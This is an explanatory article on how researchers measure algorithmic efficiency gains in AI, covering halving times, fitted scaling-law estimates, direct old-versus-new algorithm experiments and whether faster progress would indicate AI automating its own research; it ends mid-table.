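# Is algorithmic progress in AI speeding up, and would that show AI automating its own research?

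## What algorithmic efficiency means and why a faster rate would matter

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation an AI method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that gets the same result with half the computation is twice as efficient. Researchers usually measure efficiency for training, when a model's internal parameters are adjusted to fit a large body of data. They count the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a large language model now takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

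Improvement in algorithmic efficiency is also called software progress, as distinct from progress from buying more or faster chips. In its overview *AI software progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the term for better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms, because all of them let a model reach the same capability with less computation.

The rate of software progress matters beyond the cost of training because the leading AI companies are trying to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If AI systems are taking over the search for better methods, those methods should arrive faster than they used to.

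### Holding performance fixed

Machine-learning papers tend to report progress as a higher score on some test and leave out how much computation it took. Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that such gains are hard to compare, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than going from 89% to 94%. They therefore measured how much computation each method needed to reach the same score, 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the wave of interest in the field, had reached that score in 2012. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, matched it with 44 times less computation, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many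 operations per pass.

Suppose an old method scores 70% on a test after 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and a new method scores the same after 2 × 10²⁴. The old method needs four times as much computation to match the new one, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is four. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used this measure to compare techniques as different as better prompting and teaching a finished model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five.

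Suppose the developer now spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run with the new method. Its effective compute, meaning training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, is 24 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old method would need that much to do as well. Compared with a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the old method, computation has grown threefold and effective compute twelvefold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied an estimated 300,000-fold growth in the computation used by the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain on their image test over those years. This gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they regarded as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

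On a chart that plots capability against training compute, a new method's line is the old line shifted left by the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) introduces the idea with charts like this. It also shows that a single factor describes the gain only if the two lines are parallel, which is not the case for some methods because their advantage grows with the size of the training run.

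### Halving times, yearly factors and "twice as fast"

Some researchers report software progress as a halving time, the number of months it takes to halve the computation needed to reach a fixed performance. Others report the factor by which that computation falls each year. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings a year, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/h).

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years equals a halving of the compute needed for the same performance every 16 months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the fast end, with a halving time of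 2 months for models from 2023 to 2025.

| Halving time | Halvings per year | Yearly factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7x | Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 5.3x | Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval |
| 2 months | 6 | 64x | MIRI, higher of two estimates |

Some figures that look different are nearly the same when converted to the same unit. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 8-month halving time with a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a separate estimate of about 3x a year. Those two rates are equivalent to halving times of about 6 and 7½ months. When halving times are short, a small difference in months makes a large difference in the yearly factor. Shortening the halving time from 16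 months to 15 raises the factor only from 1.68x to 1.74x, but shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises it from 16x to 64x.

Rates of improvement from separate sources add up. Ho and colleagues start from the rule that training computation is roughly six times the number of model parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and they treat better methods as increasing the effective amount of both. If better methods double both effective amounts every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

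Progress that runs "twice as fast" doubles the exponent, not the yearly factor. At 2.8x a year, the computation requirement halves about one and a half times annually. Twice as fast means about three halvings, or 8x a year. Doubling 2.8x would give only 5.6x, which is about two-thirds faster. Three times as fast means about four and a half halvings, or nearly 23x. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey of forecasters by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, follows this usage. It defines a threefold acceleration as two years that bring as large a relative rise in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, or a former year's progress every four months. On a logarithmic chart, the rate is the slope of the line, so the slope ratio, the slope after a chosen date divided by the slope before it, is how many times faster progress has become.

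### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Software progress can mean two things, and their rates may differ widely. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the strongest models at a given amount of computation. Catch-up progress is how fast computation requirements fall for a capability that has already been achieved. The 70% example describes catch-up progress, since someone had already reached that score.

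Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how old methods would have performed at scales where nobody used them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* illustrates the problem with a developer in 2012 who scales up the methods of the day until they match much later models. Nobody did this, and if somebody had, the comparison would have been another measurement of catch-up progress. METR's definition of effective compute relies on the same hypothetical, since it depends on how much more computation the old algorithms would have needed if a team had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Researchers usually estimate frontier progress by training a family of small models with old methods, plotting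 performance against computation, and extending the curve.

Catch-up progress can be faster than frontier progress for reasons that have little to do with better research. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, for about 3% of the training computation. This roughly thirtyfold reduction leaves out the computation used to train BERT, and it does not improve the best available model. Later developers also know that a capability is possible, and often roughly how the first developer achieved it. Frontier progress is therefore the relevant measure of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Catch-up progress affects how quickly a capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets, and is only indirect evidence about the frontier.

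### A jump in level and a change in rate

A chart can plot the computation needed to reach a fixed score against the date, using a logarithmic scale on which each gridline marks a tenfold difference. Steady software progress then appears as a straight line sloping down. One important discovery can cause a one-off jump in level, where the line drops at a single date and then continues at its old slope. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate, where the line falls more steeply from some date on, without a sudden drop, and keeps moving further below the old trend.

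Early on, a one-off jump and a lasting increase in the rate can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the old trend is a halving every 8 months. A one-off fourfold gain puts the field 16 months ahead of that trend permanently. If the rate instead doubles, to a halving every 4 months, the lead also reaches fourfold after 16 months. After 32 months, the lead from the faster rate is sixteenfold, while the lead from the jump is still fourfold. A yearly average can also mislead, because the gain would be about 11x in the year of the jump, which looks like progress at more than twice the old speed, and 2.8x again the next year.

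A one-off jump and a steeper trend can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with models that do not. On three of its four capability measures, the reasoning models show a jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

### The feedback loop

Automated research could produce a trend break by feeding back on itself. Suppose a company's AI system becomes good enough to write and debug the code for experiments. Researchers can then test more ideas each month, and some will reduce the computation that a training run needs. The company can use the same chips to train a more capable system or run more copies of the one it has. The new system takes on more of the work, perhaps choosing which ideas to test or interpreting the results, and the next improvement comes sooner.

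Each step can also fall short. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, emphasises that software progress takes both ideas and the computation to test them. An AI system that multiplies the ideas but leaves the supply of chips unchanged may mostly increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested. Ideas can also become harder to find. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2017 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that the regular doubling of transistor density on computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The loop can therefore speed up research for a time and then fade. Whether it sustains itself depends on how much efficiency each additional unit of research effort adds.

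Algorithmic efficiency is a natural place to look for signs that AI is speeding up its own research, because more efficient algorithms are a product of that research. Lines of code and hours saved measure activity, much of which can go into ideas that fail. In principle, efficiency also separates better methods from bigger budgets. A company that doubles its spending on chips will get a better model even if its methods haven't improved, but the computation needed to reach a fixed score won't change. Chan and colleagues include efficiency among their proposed measures of research automation, and expect "large and sustained increases" if AI is helping to discover improvements faster. They add that the measure does not identify the cause. The benefit of some methods depends on scale, so larger training runs can look like new discoveries, and a company that hires more people or buys more computation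 for experiments may find better methods faster with no help from AI.

### Why efficiency is an awkward signal

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from other quantities, some of which are also estimates. They need to know how much computation was used to train each model, which companies often do not publish. They also need a test that stays informative for years, but most tests soon become too easy. Epoch AI found that published estimates of efficiency gains in the main training stage ranged from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error bars. Even with full information, small choices can change the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped there.

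A company's rate of discovery could also speed up for months before the change appeared in public data. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described, so a company has reason to test an idea at several sizes before using it in a major training run. The run, the release and outside testing then add more time. After that, it would take several more models to tell a faster rate from a one-off jump.

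Companies have a commercial reason to hide the most useful evidence. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and kept the right to redact it. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers.

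To get around these obstacles, some researchers fit statistical models to past systems or run old and new algorithms side by side. Others track benchmark scores, prices and public optimisation contests, whose results anyone can inspect. METR's work inside Anthropic and economic models of research bear more directly on what causes a faster rate and how long it could last.

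## Estimates from historical models, 2012 to 2023

Three studies, together covering models from 2012 to 2023, estimate the earlier rate of software progress, which is needed to judge whether it has sped up. Their central estimates range from 1.7x to 3.9x a year, depending on the kind of AI and the method, and the error bars are wide. All three look only at the computation needed to train a model from scratch, so they leave out gains from techniques that developers apply afterwards, such as better prompting.

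### Image classifiers

To estimate their halving time of 16 months, Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of AlexNet and about a dozen later image classifiers, with mostly standard settings, until each matched AlexNet's score. They calculated the computation each model needed by multiplying its operations per image by the number of images it had processed up to that point. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 4.3 times less computation than AlexNet, MobileNet (2017) 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet (2017 and 2018) 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet (2019) 44 times less.

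Progress between these records was uneven. Going by year of publication, the computation requirement halved about once a year from 2012 to 2014, took more than two years to halve between 2014 and 2017, and then halved about once a year again until 2019. The last change more than doubled the speed of progress but only returned it to its earlier pace, which a comparison of the last two periods alone would miss.

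Measured efficiency also depended on training details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops, many models reached AlexNet's score much sooner, and measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold. At a halving time of 16 months, that equals 16 to 32 months of progress.

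The choice of task made a larger difference. When Hernandez and Brown used a harder image-recognition target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, they found a halving time of 17 months, close to their main result. For machine translation they found a 61-fold gain in three years, or a halving every 6 months (about 4x a year). They also found an eightfold gain in a year for the board game Go and a fivefold gain in two months for the video game Dota. Each of these gains came mainly from a single research group, and they did not treat the rates as comparable with progress across a whole field.

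*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated the rate for image classifiers from the accuracy, training computation and number of training images of more than a hundred published models, without retraining any. It fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow over time as methods improve. Effective compute doubled every 8.95 months on average (95% confidence interval 3.55 to 25.40 months), which is 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.4x to about 10x.

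Erdil and Besiroglu's rate is nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's for the same test. They attribute part of the gap to the choice of accuracy target. Older methods may need enormous amounts of computation to reach a high score, so a harder target makes newer methods look better. Their halving time was 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and less than one month for 88%. These accuracies count only the model's first guess, a measure on which AlexNet scores about 63%. Near AlexNet's level, their halving time is still about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the target explains only part of the gap. Most of the rest must come from the method.

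Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that modern software libraries made the old designs that Hernandez and Brown reran look more efficient than they were. This explanation is weaker, because Hernandez and Brown counted arithmetic operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

Neither study can show whether the pace changed. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a single constant rate because they had too few models, most of them from later years, to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against concluding that the pace of innovation was constant.

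### A scaling law with a time term

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers, and 231 of them had the required test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The scores came from three collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Each score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. They used at most three models from any one paper so that a few long papers would not dominate the result.

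The starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow, that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The term A/N^α is the error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in their main analysis because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and found that including it hardly changed the halving time.

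The scaling law has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added a time term. They treated a year of better methods as if it made both the model and the dataset larger by a constant percentage. This turns the formula into:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two errors while N and D stay the same. Ho and colleagues then fitted A, B, α, β, p and q to the scores, with a separate A and B for each of the three tests. They tried about 90 combinations of formula and settings, and judged each by how well it predicted the score of a model left out of the fit. Their preferred combination accounted for about 91% of the variation in those scores.

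The halving time follows from the fitted values. Suppose better methods shrink the data error by a factor of e^(−q) in a year. A developer with the old methods could get the same reduction by enlarging the dataset by a factor of e^(q/β), so the effective amount of data grows at a yearly rate of q/β. The effective number of parameters likewise grows at p/α. The two rates add up, so the halving time in years is:

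ln 2 / (p/α + q/β)

The preprint's central values were α = 0.068, p = 0.004, β = 0.040 and q = 0.036. They give rates of 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data, or 0.96 in total. Dividing ln 2 (0.69) by 0.96 gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. To measure the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times on random resamples of their data. The median halving time was 8.4 months, and 95% of the results fell between 4.5 and 14.3 months. The preprint's summary rounds these to "8 months" and "5 to 14 months".

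In this calculation almost all the progress comes from using data better, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found that progress in vision came almost entirely from using computation better. However, the split in Ho and colleagues' results is not reliable. Across the resampled fits, high values of p tended to go with low values of q, and neither was statistically significant on its own, though their combined effect was.

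Ho and colleagues also tried a direct check, by finding later models that matched the loss of a well-known earlier one and comparing the computation used. In the preprint, the computation needed halved about every 15 months for models that matched Megatron-LM, every 6 months for GPT-2 and every 7 months for Gopher, which are large language models released between 2019 and 2021. The researchers put little weight on this check because few later models had suitable scores and the result varied so much with the reference model.

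### Why the interval widened

The 2024 NeurIPS version of the paper kept the estimate of about 8 months but gave a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. The earlier interval was at the 95% level, which normally makes an interval wider, so uncertainty increased by more than the difference in their widths. Each version has two sets of results, one from the preferred formula and one that pools several formulas.

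| Version | Fit | Median halving time | Interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) |
| Preprint | Ten best fits pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9x (1.6x–256x) |
| Conference | Preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9x (2.1x–12x) |
| Conference | All formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 3.0x (1.4x–133x) |

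The conference version's range is wider mostly because its summary quotes a different result. The preprint's 5 to 14 months is the uncertainty that remains if the preferred formula is right, while the conference version's 2 to 22 months also covers the possibility that another formula is better. Ho and colleagues also changed how they pooled the results. The preprint combined the ten best-fitting pairs of formula and setting, so the same formula could appear more than once. The conference version counted each formula once, which showed more of the disagreement between formulas. The pooled 95% interval is 0.9 to 24.6 months.

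They also rechecked the data and corrected errors, which moved the preferred formula's median estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The new median is well within the preprint's interval, but it raises the yearly rate from 2.7x to 3.9x, with the same method and nearly the same models.

Expressed as yearly efficiency gains, the preprint's rounded interval runs from 1.8x to 5.3x and the conference version's from 1.5x to 64x. The fast end of the wider interval is hard to believe, because 64x a year would multiply efficiency by about 10¹⁶ in nine years. Even the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their dataset. They are also sceptical of the shortest halving times. The slow end, around 1.5x a year, is more plausible and is slower than Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image classifiers.

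Some sources of error aren't included in any of these intervals. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some companies have better methods than others, and companies decide how much data and computation to use after seeing how well their methods work. If companies with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the gain from methods to data and understates software progress. If better methods let a company use less data, the fit overstates software progress.

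Whitfill simulated the effect using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, with true progress set at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed methods vary between companies.

Whitfill also compared estimates of the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed and about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is q/β, a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If the experimental value is right, Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8x a year would fall to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of their models. About 80% of them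 used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range where the competing exponents fit the data almost equally well.

Whitfill's objection matters for detecting a speed-up because a change in how companies match their budgets to their methods could raise or lower the estimated rate without any change in the pace of discovery.

### Whether the rate changed between 2012 and 2023

Ho and colleagues tested for a change by allowing one rate of progress before a cutoff and another after it, using the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. The median halving time was always shorter after the cutoff. The difference was slight for every cutoff except 2017, when it was very pronounced. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but added that they could have missed a weaker change because their approach was "statistically under-powered".

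The tests share most of their models, so the five results are not independent. The result for 2017 is also fragile because only a few models determine the rate before then. Some of the apparent gain around that time may be an artefact of testing. Developers were switching from vocabularies of whole words to word fragments, which can cut perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model.

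There was also a real jump in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To measure it, Ho and colleagues let the formula multiply a transformer's loss by a constant factor, then calculated the compute-equivalent gain over older designs. The gain was 7.2x in the preprint (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x) and 9.6x in the conference version (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x). On a logarithmic scale, the higher figure is about 23% of all the gains they estimated for the nine years from 2014, or roughly two years of progress at the average rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes an even larger share to the transformer, based on experiments with old and new designs.

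If a formula allows only for a change in the rate, a sudden jump near the cutoff may show up as faster progress afterwards. Dividing the 22,000-fold total by the transformer's 9.6-fold gain leaves about 2,300-fold for everything else, which is a halving time of nearly 10 months, or 2.4x a year. This split is rough, because the transformer may also have made later improvements possible.

A comparison within a single type of design would avoid the problem, but there were too few models. Ho and colleagues' data contained 103 transformers and 127 models of other kinds, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. In the preprint, fitting the formula to the non-transformers alone gave a halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse, so the data cannot show whether the older designs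 were improving, let alone whether they improved at a different rate than transformers.

The gains from smaller innovations are also hard to estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law, often called Chinchilla, gave developers a better way to divide computation between model size and training data. Epoch AI put the gain at 8 to 16 months of progress in its summary of the preprint. The conference version lowered the estimate to between 1.25x and 1.6x, or 3 to 5 months at a halving time of 8 months.

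Ho and colleagues found a clearer trend in the share of improvement due to better methods, which shrank over time. More computation and data accounted for between 60% and 95% of the improvement in scores. Besiroglu, who co-led the work, does not interpret this as a slowdown. He said in *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a news item from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that "algorithmic progress has remained at a roughly constant rate" while developers scaled up computation substantially. The test with a 2018 cutoff fits his view, since the estimated rate rose slightly after that date.

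### From 1.7x to 2.8x to 4x

In order of publication, the best-known estimates can look like an acceleration. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate is 1.7x a year, Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is 2.8x, and in January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about 4x. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites the 2020 figure, which his team at OpenAI had published, and writes that the rate has "probably sped up significantly since".

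These figures differ in subject, in method and in what they count.

| Source | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Reruns of published designs, fixed target | 1.7x |
| Hernandez and Brown | Machine translation, three-year gain | Comparison of two designs, fixed target | 3.9x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 on | Fitted formula | 2.5x |
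| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 2.7x to 3.9x |
| Amodei | Language models, around 2024 | Guess | about 4x |

The 1.7x estimate is for images and the 2.8x estimate is for language. Hernandez and Brown had already found a gain of close to 4x a year in translation between an older design from 2014 and the transformer in 2017. At least on this one comparison, language was improving faster than image recognition well before 2020, and at about the speed Amodei guessed for 2025. The two estimates also use different methods. For image classifiers alone, Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted formula gives 2.5x a year, while Hernandez and Brown's reruns give 1.7x, so about three-quarters of the difference between 1.7x and 2.8x, on a logarithmic scale, appears with no change of subject.

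Amodei's 4x figure covers more than the others. He describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers", improvements that let a developer reach the same capability for less money. He says companies regularly find small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. His examples include changes to a model's design and more efficient ways of running it on the hardware. He notes that the 1.68x figure leaves out efficiency and hardware, but does not say whether his 4x includes them. Later in the essay he uses 4x as the yearly fall in the cost of training a model of a given quality. If that fall includes gains from better chips, and chips improve at the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, they contribute 1.4x a year. That leaves 2.8x for software, which matches the central estimate of the 2024 study.

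Amodei runs a leading AI company and can see results that outsiders cannot, so his view that progress has sped up carries some weight. But he gives no data or error bars, and he starts from a figure for image classifiers. The difference between 2.8x and 4x is also about as large as the amount by which Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate changed when a dataset was corrected.

### How large a change could have gone unnoticed

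Steady progress and accelerating progress can have the same average halving time. If the halving time was 12 months in the first half of the period and 6 months in the second, the yearly factor rose from 2x to 4x, a slope ratio of two. The average over the whole period would still be 8 months, the same as with steady progress at that rate.

A rough calculation supports Ho and colleagues' judgement that their test was too weak to find anything except a very large change. Measured in halvings a year, the preprint's 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.7, or about 0.9 on either side of the middle. When a straight line is fitted to evenly spread data, the uncertainty in the difference between the slopes of the two halves is four times the uncertainty in the overall slope. The two halves would therefore have to differ by about 3.7 halvings a year for the test to detect a change. The average over the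 whole period was only about 1.4, so even with no progress in the first half and a halving about every four months in the second, the difference would have been only 2.9. Ho and colleagues' data are less regular than this calculation assumes.

The intervals also set a minimum for later claims of a speedup. A new estimate made in the same way would need a halving time shorter than 5 months (more than 5.3x a year) to fall outside the preprint's interval, and shorter than 2 months (more than 64x a year) to fall outside the conference version's. Those trends would be 1.6 and 4 times as steep as the central estimate of a halving every 8 months. The higher of MIRI's two estimates for models from 2023 to 2025, a halving every 2 months, only reaches the edge of the wider interval, and it comes from a different method.

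## Experiments that compare old and new algorithms directly

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork in fitted estimates by training old and new designs themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did with image classifiers. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues took the same approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, revised a year later) to find which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023. Most of the innovations they tested mattered little, and most of the gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

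### Swapping out one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues built a small transformer from current components, then put older components back and retrained it. They tried an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), an older way of marking each token's position in the text, and an older learning-rate schedule. They also reversed changes to the network's activation function and to the normalisation that keeps its internal values in a stable range. They calculated each newer component's compute-equivalent gain from the loss on unseen web text.

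Every gain was below 4x. The newer optimiser, Adam, and the newer form of normalisation gained about 2x each, and most other changes gained much less. The gains also overlapped. A "retro" transformer with four old components was only about 1.3 times less efficient than the modern one, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 3.5x, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI progress may unfold. Multiplying the gains from a long list of published improvements can therefore greatly overstate their combined effect.

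The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other published work that innovations they had not tested would add a further gain of less than 10x. Together, the tested and untested innovations would explain a gain of less than 100x at small scale, far short of 22,000x.

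*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Josephson's team added three improvements to a scaled-down version of GPT-2 and gained about 3.5x, compared with the 10x to 50x or more reported in published work for methods that help only in large runs. One of the three, FlashAttention, does the same arithmetic in less time, so part of the 3.5x may come from faster execution rather than less computation.

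### An advantage that grows with scale

To see whether the gains depended on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted a curve to the best results:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training computation, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss that any model can reach on this text. A sets the height of the curve, and α determines how quickly more computation reduces the loss. α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the LSTM falls further behind with every increase in computation.

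The fitted curves give the computation an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

| Transformer's training run | LSTM run needed to match it | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6x |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 15x |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 37x |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 91x |

Each tenfold increase in the size of the transformer's training run multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, which makes the transformer a scale-dependent innovation. By contrast, the curves for the modern and retro transformers were almost parallel, so the components that differ between them give roughly the same gain at any size.

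The other scale-dependent change is the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law. Until 2022, developers followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended using most of any extra computation to train a larger model. Chinchilla showed that model and data should grow at about the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules mathematically, without training any models. By their formula, the gain from the newer rule is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7x at 10²³.

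Gundlach and colleagues combined all the gains, projected them to the size of the largest runs, and accounted for a 6,930x improvement between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes made up 2,700x of that, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. The revised version lowers the total to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, which is still about four-fifths of the 22,000x on a logarithmic scale. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers (which split text into the units a model processes) or many small innovations could explain the rest.

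The totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to runs of 10²³ FLOP extends the curves by more than five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues held the curves to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, equivalent to halving times of about 15 and 9 months. When the curves were not held to that loss, the total ranged from 17x to more than 2 million x.

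The result also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM, which few people have ever trained at scale. Removing dropout, a form of random deletion recommended for older LSTMs, cut one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap with the transformer or change how it grows. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale over the sizes tested, and weaker evidence of how large it is in a modern training run.

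### Exponential against one reference, flat against another

The measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison, because the gain over some methods grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. All use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while their gain over transformers without a mixture of experts stays at 2x.

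Both measurements are correct. An LSTM would need ever more computation to keep up, but nobody in this example has discovered anything after the start of the series. The growing gain comes from using an old discovery in larger runs. Extrapolating the 63% would correctly predict how far LSTMs will fall behind, but it would not show how much better next year's methods will be than this year's.

The line may not be quite flat in practice. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains from mixtures of experts, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain increased with scale. If the gain does increase with scale, the growth rate against ordinary transformers would be above zero, again without any new discovery.

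Holding the size of the training run constant removes much of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues project a gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 if training runs grow as they did historically. Forethought compares this with a gain of 155x if runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that size, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the remaining gain comes from the switch to the transformer, so progress after the switch would be much slower at a constant size.

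### How larger training runs can bend the trend

If measured efficiency depends on scale, a change in how fast training runs grow can look like a change in how fast researchers make discoveries. Suppose researchers find improvements at a steady rate of 1.5x a year, and these work equally well at any scale. Before the period began, they also adopted one scale-dependent method, whose advantage over the reference doubles with each tenfold increase in training computation. Runs grow tenfold every two years for four years. Then the company raises more money, and its runs grow a hundredfold in the next two years.

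| Year | Size of run | Gain from scale | Gain from discoveries | Measured efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 2 | 10x | 2x | 2.3x | 4.5x |
| 4 | 100x | 4x | 5.1x | 20x |
| 6 | 10,000x | 16x | 11.4x | 182x |

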